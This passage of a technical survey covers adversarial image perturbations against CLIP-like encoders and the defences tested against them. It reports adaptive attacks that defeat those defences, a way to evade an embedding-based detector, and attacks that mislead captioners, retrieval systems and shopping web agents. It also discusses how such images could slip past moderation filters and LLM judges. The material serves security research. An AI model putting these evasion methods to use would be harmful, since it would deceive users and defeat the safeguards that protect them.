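Random noise does almost nothing, so the direction of the perturbation matters. More steps help against stronger attacks but reduce accuracy on clean images, which fell from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet with five steps. The defender therefore has to guess how strong the attack will be. Adding TTC to fine-tuned encoders also raised accuracy at 1/255, from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE but only from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA. *FPT-Noise* (2025), another counterattack method, reports a gain of 52.4 percentage points over plain CLIP at 1/255, also against attackers who know the weights but not the defence.

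Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, found TTC much weaker against a longer attack. With 100 steps at 4/255, its accuracy averaged only 6.8% across ten datasets. They attribute this to the test TTC uses to detect false stability, which measures how far an image's embedding moves under noise. As attacks grew stronger, this movement rose on some datasets, fell on others, and sometimes both rose and fell on the same dataset.

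The MAC defence makes a second version of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling it, and sometimes adding blur or noise or altering its colours. It counterattacks both versions, then alters each once more and measures how far the embedding moves. This distance increased steadily with attack strength on all 20 datasets tested. The further the embedding moves, the more of the counterattack MAC applies. It then averages the two versions' similarities to each label. Under the 100-step attack, MAC kept 45.2% accuracy, and its clean accuracy of 58.7% was almost the same as plain CLIP's.

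An adversarial image can show false stability under noise and still be unstable across altered copies. Random noise spreads over all pixel directions and changes the image very little along the ones the attack used, while a rotation or shift moves the whole perturbation relative to the encoder's patches. MAC's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy under attack fell from 45.2% to 6.0% without the geometric changes, but fell by at most three points without noise, blur or colour changes.

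### Accuracy that rises under attack

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the embedding directly. It encodes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and takes the difference between the original embedding and each copy's embedding. For clean images, these differences point in scattered directions. If they point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding along their average to undo the attack.

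ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy across 13 datasets under a ten-step attack at 4/255, compared with 60.2% on clean images. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, so the 80.9% reflects a weakness of the attack.

An ordinary untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the true label. The push reveals where the embedding came from, so a defence that reverses it gets the correct label from the attack itself. Su and Balogh investigated this themselves by varying how much the attack depended on the true label and measuring ATAC's accuracy on six datasets.

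| Attack | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| Ordinary, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| Stops as soon as the label changes | 54.1% |
| Maximises distance from the original embedding, without a label | 37.5% |
| Aims for a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

The defence became more accurate when the perturbation budget was large enough to ruin the picture. Attacks whose perturbations carried less information about the true label lowered its accuracy, by about a third for the one that stops early and by more than half for the last two. None of these attacks used knowledge of ATAC. The targeted result is the most relevant to embedding attacks, which also push the image towards a chosen point in the embedding space and can be run without knowing what the picture shows.

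Other test-time defences may benefit from the same leak. On photographs of aircraft, MAC with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder was more accurate under attack (31.3%) than on clean images (28.0%). Su and Balogh's explanation fits this result at least as well as Kim and Um's interpretation that the counterattack restores damaged embeddings very well.

### Attacks that include the counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe describe an adaptive attack on TTC but give no results for it. It approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step and optimises the perturbation through that step. Su and Balogh ran two other adaptive attacks on TTC and two on ATAC, all at 4/255. The stronger attack on TTC tries to find images whose embeddings the counterattack can hardly move. The stronger attack on ATAC makes the differences between copies consistent, to trigger the correction, while maximising the error of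 the whole system.

| Defence | Test | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Su and Balogh, six datasets | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | Su and Balogh, six datasets | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| MAC | Kim and Um, ten datasets | 45.2% | 17.5% |

An attack that tried to keep ATAC's correction switched off was less effective, leaving 24.3%. Su and Balogh call the remaining 7.2% nontrivial and point out that the attack took more than four times as long per image as the one on TTC, though that was still only 0.65 seconds.

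MAC's 17.5% is the best figure in the table, but it was measured against an attack that could have been stronger. Kim and Um ran the full defence to calculate each prediction, and calculated the gradient as if the defence returned the image unchanged. This is a standard way to handle steps that have no gradient, but it doesn't tell the attacker how the counterattack responds to changes in the pixels, which the attacker needs to know to exploit it. The attack also used only one random starting point. A better approximation of the gradient might lower the figure further.

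The comparisons with fine-tuned encoders in these studies also make the test-time methods look better than they are. Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned FARE on a small version of ImageNet, and it kept 3.7% accuracy at 4/255. Khodabandeh and colleagues' version was trained on the full ImageNet and kept 18.2% under a stronger attack on a similar set of datasets. MAC has about the same accuracy under adaptive attack and much higher clean accuracy, which would be an advantage if its robustness held up against better attacks.

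### Returning the image to natural data

Purification replaces a suspicious image with a similar one that is natural according to a generative model. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code, adds a little randomness and rebuilds the image from it. The code is too short to keep much of a perturbation's fine pattern. The defence rebuilds each image ten times, runs the rest of the system on every version and takes the most common answer. Neither the encoder nor the downstream system needs retraining.

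They tested this on adversarial images that Zhang, Jha and colleagues had made to attack ImageBind, with BindDiffusion as the downstream system. A classifier then labelled the pictures that BindDiffusion generated.

| Input and treatment | Target ranked first | Original label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, no defence | 0% | 42% |
| Attacked image, no defence | 62% | 0% |
| Attacked image, JPEG | 0% | 25% |
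| Attacked image, random rotation and shift | 0% | 32% |
| Attacked image, VAE once | 0% | 22% |
| Attacked image, VAE ten times with a vote | 0% | 43% |
| Attacked image, diffusion model ten times with a vote | 0% | 34% |

Every treatment stopped this attack, including plain JPEG. The methods differed in how much of the original content they recovered. The vote mattered more for recovery than the VAE, which did slightly worse than JPEG when used once. Purification raised the similarity between the attacked and clean images' embeddings from 0.11 to 0.82. The VAE added about 0.3 seconds to a process that took 18 seconds.

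Akbarian and colleagues also ran an attack that optimised the perturbation through the VAE. They counted a target similarity of 0.8 as success. The attack did not reach it on any image within 3,000 steps, and most attempts ended below 0.19. Without the VAE, the attack generally passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. The 0.8 threshold was strict, but 0.19 is also below the 0.26 that had been enough to change zero-shot labels on ImageBind.

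This is the only adaptive attack here that failed completely, and Akbarian and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradient. An attack can fail for that reason even if a harmful perturbation exists, as attacks on JPEG would without the smooth approximation. The paper does not describe a gradient-free attack or one that averages the gradient over many random reconstructions, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence. Until someone tries both, the result shows only that a straightforward attack through the VAE does not work.

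CLIPure purifies the embedding instead of the image, which avoids reconstructing a picture. According to Su and Balogh, it removes noise from the embedding and judges how likely the result is, using either a diffusion model or cosine similarity. However, a likely embedding can still misrepresent the image. Dou and colleagues' attack tries to match the embedding of a tiger picture. If it came close enough, a purifier using only the embedding could not distinguish it from that of an ordinary tiger picture and would not correct it.

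### Detecting attacked images by their location

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP to protect other models. They found that perturbations made to fool an ordinary classifier also shift an image's CLIP embedding, and that the shift has a consistent direction. The centre of the attacked images moved steadily further from the centre of the clean ones as the budget grew. Their detector, A4D, looks for this shift with text:

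1. Encode ten prompts such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".
2. Measure the similarity of 200 clean images to each prompt, and rescale each prompt's similarities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the ten values that varies most across the clean images.
4. Calculate the same sum for a new image. A high score suggests an attack.

The table shows how often A4D gave a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The images come from Tiny-ImageNet, and the attacks with a fixed budget had a budget of 8/255.

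| Classifier under attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for small perturbations rather than using the full perturbation budget. Krakover and colleagues found that these perturbations follow the edges in the image, while those from other attacks look more like noise. Attacked images therefore do not all cluster together, and A4D mainly recognises those that look noisy to CLIP. Prompt wording also matters in ways that are hard to predict. "An image with noise" separates attacked images from clean ones, but "A noisy image" does not. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand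 based on their performance on validation data, so the method depends on known attacks more than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

None of the seven attacks they tested aimed at CLIP or at the detector. An attacker who did aim at them would have a simple task. Let $z$ be the image embedding, $p_j$ the embedding of prompt $j$, $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ the mean and standard deviation from step 2, and $v_j$ the weights from step 3. The score is

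$$\sum_j v_j\,\frac{z^{\top}p_j-\mu_j}{s_j}=z^{\top}w-c,\qquad w=\sum_j\frac{v_j}{s_j}\,p_j$$

where $c$ is a constant. The detector therefore checks the embedding's position along a single direction, $w$. A targeted embedding attack could keep the score low by aiming for $t-\lambda w$ instead of the target $t$, just as GapAttack shifts its target along the gap vector. The choice of target might even be enough. Texts are much more similar to each other than photographs are to texts, so an image moved close to a text would probably get a high score, while an image moved close to another photograph might not.

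Attackers can evade some detectors that rely on an embedding's location. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' attack got past simple outlier detectors most of the time by keeping the adversarial embedding near the embeddings of real images of the target.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, look for a shift in the encoder's activations that attacked images share. Their method needs no training, but it does edit one layer of the encoder. They calculated the average difference between that layer's activations for 1,000 clean ImageNet images and for attacked versions of the same images. They kept the part of this difference that lies in directions clean images hardly use, then edited the layer so that any activation in those directions produces a strong, recognisable signal. Images that trigger the signal go through a short counterattack, which first moves them away from their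 current embedding and then towards activations typical of clean images.

Across 16 datasets, the method raised average accuracy under a ten-step attack at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3%. The average shift came from ImageNet alone, so attacked images from different datasets must share part of it. But it also came from the same kind of attack as the test used, with the same budget and number of steps. An attacker who knew about the signal could add a penalty for triggering it.

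### What a certificate can guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can do harm, so it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. For an encoder, it would guarantee that if the difference between two images is within one bound, the difference between their embeddings is within another. Most certificates apply to classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Zhang, Jha and colleagues point out that such certificates do not apply directly to an encoder whose downstream systems are unknown.

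Randomised smoothing is a method that works for any network. It adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and averages the results. If each embedding has length 1, the average embedding $F(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\eta)]$ satisfies

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is large compared with $\delta$, the noisy versions of $x$ and $x+\delta$ largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ much.

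This guarantee is too weak to help against attacks on CLIP-like encoders. On ImageBind, photographs are on average only about 0.2 more similar to their own text than to unrelated text, so a useful certificate should limit the embedding's movement to that amount. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5. Limiting its effect to 0.2 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 6, six times the full range of pixel values. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.25, the formula limits the movement only to 4.9, but two averaged embeddings can never be more than 2 apart.

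Smoothing gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed list of labels, because the noisy copies can vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label receives a share $p>1/2$ of the votes, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and 99% of the votes, the radius is 0.58. That covers a change of about 0.4/255 to every pixel value. Covering 1/255 with the same share of votes takes a standard deviation of 0.65, and noise that strong would hide most of the picture. Smoothing fares better against perturbations confined to a few pixels, whose Euclidean length is smaller.

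Zhang, Jha and colleagues raise an objection to any certificate of this kind, however strong. They changed one picture by more than 0.3 of the pixel range and it still looked much the same, so its embedding should stay close to the original's. A different change, of less than 0.3, turned it into a visibly different picture, whose embedding should move away. No single radius handles both cases, because a small one leaves some attacks uncovered and a large one forces the encoder to treat different pictures as alike.

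This means no single radius can match human judgement everywhere, but a certificate could still be useful for small budgets. A change of 0.3 is about 77/255, whereas most attacks on CLIP use 1/255 to 16/255, and few pictures change their meaning within 4/255. At those budgets, the obstacle is the amount of noise that the proof requires, as calculated above.

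## What happens to systems built on an attacked encoder

An attacked embedding causes harm only when a system acts on it. A search engine may show the wrong picture, a chatbot may describe a tank as an ambulance, or a shopping agent may buy the wrong product. Each additional step between the encoder and the action is another point where the attack can weaken or fail.

### Comparing an embedding and decoding it

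Classifiers and search engines only rank similarities, so a perturbation succeeds as soon as the target ranks first. This is easy because genuine image-text pairs have low similarity, as Zhang, Suya and colleagues showed with adversarial hubs.

Filters usually compare a similarity with a fixed threshold. Dataset builders often keep an image-caption pair only if its CLIP similarity is high enough, and a moderation filter may block images too similar to a forbidden concept. A threshold for training data has to let genuine pairs through, and attacks on ImageBind at 1/255 reached about twice the similarity of genuine pairs, so such attacks could probably get a mismatched pair past the threshold. Evading a moderation filter should be even easier, because the embedding only has to move away from the forbidden concept. Both points are inferences from measured similarities, not results of tests on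 real filters.

Captioners, image generators and vision-language models turn the encoder's output into new text or images, which can still contain traces of the original picture. This is one reason Sawai and Zhou's attack changed every zero-shot label but only 57% to 65% of captions.

An attacked image can fool a search engine while a captioning model still describes it correctly. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, perturbed pictures so that a search engine would return them for unrelated questions, and added a penalty for changing the caption that a captioning model would write. When one model, BLIP, did both the searching and the captioning, the penalty raised the share of captions that survived the attack from 1.8% to 73.2%, and the attack remained almost as successful. A second model, CoCa, gave similar results. The parts of a picture that most affected the search overlapped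 by 31% with those that most affected the caption. A moderator who checks that each picture matches its caption would therefore miss many of these attacks.

### Patch-level outputs

A Vision Transformer produces one vector for each patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image. CLIP's training matches the summary vector with text, and this vector becomes the image's embedding. LLaVA and many other vision-language models discard the summary vector and pass the patch vectors through an adapter to the language model. A ViT-L/14 encoder produces 256 patch vectors for a 224×224-pixel image.

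A chatbot may not describe the target even when target similarity is high, because the summary vector can be close to the target while many patch vectors still reflect the original picture. The modality gap is also a property of the summary vectors, so it is of little use for predicting how a language model will process the patch vectors.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, designed an attack for this kind of system. It needs the image encoder but not the adapter, the language model or the user's question. If $P(x)$ stands for the patch vectors of image $x$, the attack solves

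$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\cos\big(P(x+\delta),\,P(x)\big)$$

It is untargeted, so it only pushes the patch vectors away from their original directions. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear adapter cannot cancel this movement. If $W$ is the adapter's weight matrix and $\Delta P$ the change in the patch vectors, then

$$\|\Delta P\,W\|_F\ge\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta P\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the adapter can stretch a vector. The language model's input must therefore change if this factor is above zero. The proof does not guarantee that the answer will change too. It also does not cover LLaVA-1.5, which they used in their tests and which has a nonlinear adapter.

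A second proof compares attacks on the patch vectors with attacks on the summary vector. If both attacks move their targets equally far, the attack on the summary vector changes the language model's input at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as the attack on the patch vectors, where $n$ is the number of patches. For 256 patches, this is 0.19. Attacking the patch vectors also did more damage in measurements. At 2/255, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on COCO from 115.5 to 10.8, while attacking the summary vector lowered it to 43.6. Attacking both at once was less effective than attacking the patch vectors alone.

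The next table averages results across three vision-language models, OpenFlamingo and two versions of LLaVA-1.5. Scores are CIDEr in the captioning rows, accuracy in the question-answering rows, and F1 in the last row.

| Task | No attack | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Fall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
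| Questions about written text, TextVQA | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| General questions, VQAv2 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| Whether an object is present, POPE | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

The attack ruined captions but did much less damage to answers on VQAv2. Mei and colleagues found that the language model gives more attention to the user's words when answering a question than when writing a caption (0.47 against 0.35), and slightly less to the picture (0.08 against 0.10). Guessing probably also keeps scores up. Many VQAv2 questions and all POPE questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that gets no useful information from the picture will still often be right.

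An attack through the entire model, when the attacker can run one, is still stronger than an attack on the encoder alone. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced TextVQA accuracy to 0.0%, compared with 10.1% for VEAttack. But it took about five times as long as VEAttack on the same dataset, and it needs a separate perturbation for each task.

#### Reaching a chosen description

Zini and colleagues' targeted attack achieved its best result, 47%, on Granite-Vision with a budget of 0.10 of the pixel range (about 26/255). They paired photographs at random, which made the task hard because the attack might have to make the model treat a photograph of a dog in a meadow as one of a bedside lamp.

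Schlarmann and colleagues' attack through the whole of LLaVA always produced the sentence they wanted, so low success rates do not mean that it is hard to make a language model give a false description. But attacking only the encoder is much faster. On Qwen2.5-VL, it took Zini and colleagues about 100 seconds per picture, whereas optimising through the full model took more than 20 minutes and still failed.

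#### Robust encoders as surrogates

Adversarially fine-tuned encoders such as FARE and TeCoA protect LLaVA, but Mei and colleagues found that they also help attackers, because perturbations made on them transfer better to other models. The table gives captioning scores on COCO. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the two LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the other three models, whose encoders differ from the surrogates.

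| Perturbations made on | LLaVA, original CLIP | LLaVA, FARE encoder | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made on the robust encoders lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by 26% to 33%, while those made on the original CLIP hardly affected either model. Mei and colleagues explain that a robust encoder ignores fine noise, so the attack has to make larger changes to what the picture seems to contain, and other encoders respond to those changes too. They tracked the patch vectors during the attack and found that perturbations made on the robust encoder FARE moved CLIP's vectors more than perturbations made on CLIP moved FARE's.

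FARE protects the system that uses it, even though its training acted only on the summary vector. When an attack directly targeted the patch vectors with twice the perturbation budget used in training, LLaVA kept nearly half its captioning score with FARE, compared with 3% with the original CLIP.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An attack can fail because the search doesn't return the attacker's document, or because the language model answers correctly even when given that document.

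Ju and colleagues attacked such a system by adding pictures to a collection of about 480,000 illustrated records. The system wrote the captions, so the attacker controlled only the pixels. They added three perturbed pictures for each question, and the search returned three records. Averaged over three retrievers and four vision-language models, accuracy was 17% without the collection, 30% with the original collection, and 17% with the attacked one.

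The attack's headline success rate of 77.6% counts only questions that the system answered correctly with the collection and wrongly without it. When the attack used the same pictures for a whole group of related questions, success on this measure was 51.6%, but overall accuracy fell only from 37.2% to 32.5%. The attack penalised visible changes but had no fixed perturbation budget, so its results are not comparable with those at 4/255 or 8/255.

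Any correct documents that remain among the retrieved results offer some protection. With one retriever, a single perturbed picture always appeared among the three results, but the answer became wrong in only 22.8% of eligible cases. With three perturbed pictures, the rate was 95.2%.

*HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) perturbed the picture that the user submits with a question and left the collection unchanged. With a CLIP retriever, the share of questions for which the search found a passage containing the answer fell from 50.6% to 14.0%. The score for the final answers fell much less, from 38.5 to 28.4. Even this smaller drop may overstate the danger, because the attack gives the retriever and the language model differently perturbed versions of the picture, which someone who uploads a single file cannot do.

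Some systems answer questions by searching screenshots of document pages. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added one page, perturbed within a budget of 8/255, to a collection of 1,000. They wanted the system to retrieve the page and give an answer they had chosen. The table shows how often the search ranked that page first when the attack targeted one chosen query and when it targeted every query a user might enter.

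| Retriever | Correct page first, no attack | Attacked page first, one chosen query | Attacked page first, any query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 21% | 100% | 90–98% |
| GME | 58% | 60–80% | 0% |
| ColPali | 67% | 40–60% | 0% |

CLIP was the easiest to attack and the worst at finding the right page. GME and ColPali, two newer retrievers trained for documents, blocked the attack on all queries but not the attack on a single query, although the single-query figures come from only five starting pages each. Shereen and colleagues connect the difference to the modality gap, which is wide in CLIP and small in the other two. That agrees with the results on adversarial hubs, but the retrievers differ in other ways, such as ColPali comparing a query with many vectors per page instead of one.

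### Web agents

A web agent is a program that uses a vision-language model to operate a browser for its user. It typically takes a screenshot, labels the items on the page, prompts the model to choose one, extracts the label from the output and clicks that item. An attacker who sells something on the site may control one product picture.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. In all 2,250 test tasks, the agent had chosen a different item before the attack. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, two earlier image attacks succeeded in only 9% to 18% of cases. One steers the model's description or reasoning, which often leaves the click unchanged. The other targets a fixed label, but the agent relabels the items each time the page loads, so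 that label may belong to another product.

The WebMirage attack succeeded in 85% to 96% of cases. It optimises the picture through the whole vision-language model, over many page layouts, and targets only the words from which the agent extracts its click. One agent made the mistaken click in 90% of tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 87%, so its later steps rarely corrected the mistake. The attacker had the agent's code and model weights, and the tests used the same page layouts as the optimisation.

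Attackers without this access do much worse. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) perturbed pictures using several public CLIP models as surrogates, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The perturbations changed what GPT-4o identified in 65.8% of cases and what Qwen-2.5VL identified in 70%, for example from an apple to an orange. The effect on choices was smaller. When agents picked one of eight products, perturbing a product's picture raised its share of selections from 11.8% to 18.8% with GPT-4.1 and from 6.5% to 25.3% with Qwen-2.5VL.

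Rewriting the product's description worked better than perturbing its picture. In a shopping test, GPT-4.1 chose the attacker's product 67% of the time when only the text was rewritten and 71% when the picture was also perturbed. In a similar test with films, perturbing the picture as well had no added effect. All of these models now have successors, which the experiments do not cover.

### Vehicles and robots

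There is much less evidence on physical actions than on chatbots and web agents. Zini and colleagues cite *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), in which perturbations made vehicles leave their intended path in 70% of physical trials. That attack was optimised through the whole driving model, so the result does not show what an attack on the encoder alone would do. A robot that plans its movements from encoder outputs could inherit the encoder's errors. The size of the effect would depend on how the robot combines those outputs with other sensors and earlier frames, so it cannot be inferred from tests on chatbots and web agents.

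### What limits the harm in practice

An attacker often does not know which encoder a system uses. When Ju and colleagues tested their perturbed pictures on a different retriever, only 3% of questions returned at least one of them. Shereen and colleagues' perturbed pages never appeared when the surrogate models used to make them included neither the system's retriever nor its language model. Keeping the encoder secret gives less protection against attacks with simpler goals, such as changing which object a model recognizes, as Jiang and colleagues' success with GPT-4o shows.

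Companies also retrain encoders, so attackers can use the published version only as a surrogate. Luo and colleagues tested an earlier attack on a CLIP model and on a version fine-tuned for retrieval. The attack cut the share of successful searches by 75% on the original model and by 24% on the fine-tuned one. Their own attack, designed for retrieval, still cut it by 57% on the fine-tuned model, so retraining helps mainly against attacks that don't account for it.

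Resizing and recompression destroy some perturbations, but an attacker can include known processing steps, such as JPEG compression, in the optimisation. Han and colleagues did this for the agents' resizing. Their success rate was lowest on home-services sites, at 69% to 80%, possibly because these sites show smaller pictures. Jiang and colleagues optimised over many crops of each picture so that the perturbation would survive at different resolutions. It is harder to predict how a real website will process an uploaded file. Han and colleagues inserted their pictures into pages in a browser they controlled, so the pictures never went through the sites' own compression.

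Attacks that can change only pixels are less effective when a search also uses captions. Ju and colleagues reused their attack pictures on a second dataset. When the search compared the query only with the pictures in the collection, the attack pictures misled 49% to 69% of eligible answers. When captions and pictures counted equally, they misled 2% to 14%. However, giving captions more weight also made the search worse at finding the correct records.

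Checks on the results help less once the attacker adapts to them. Shereen and colleagues let the system retrieve five pages instead of one, which stopped the attack on all queries. With CLIP, optimising the attack for five pages made it partly effective again. They also used a second vision-language model to judge whether the pages and the answer were relevant. Two of the three judges detected nearly every attack. Attacks optimised against a particular judge usually got past it but failed against the others, so a judge that the attacker cannot identify may still be useful.

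None of these studies documents a real attack on a deployed service that used such a perturbation. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and the people affected would have little reason to examine the pixels.
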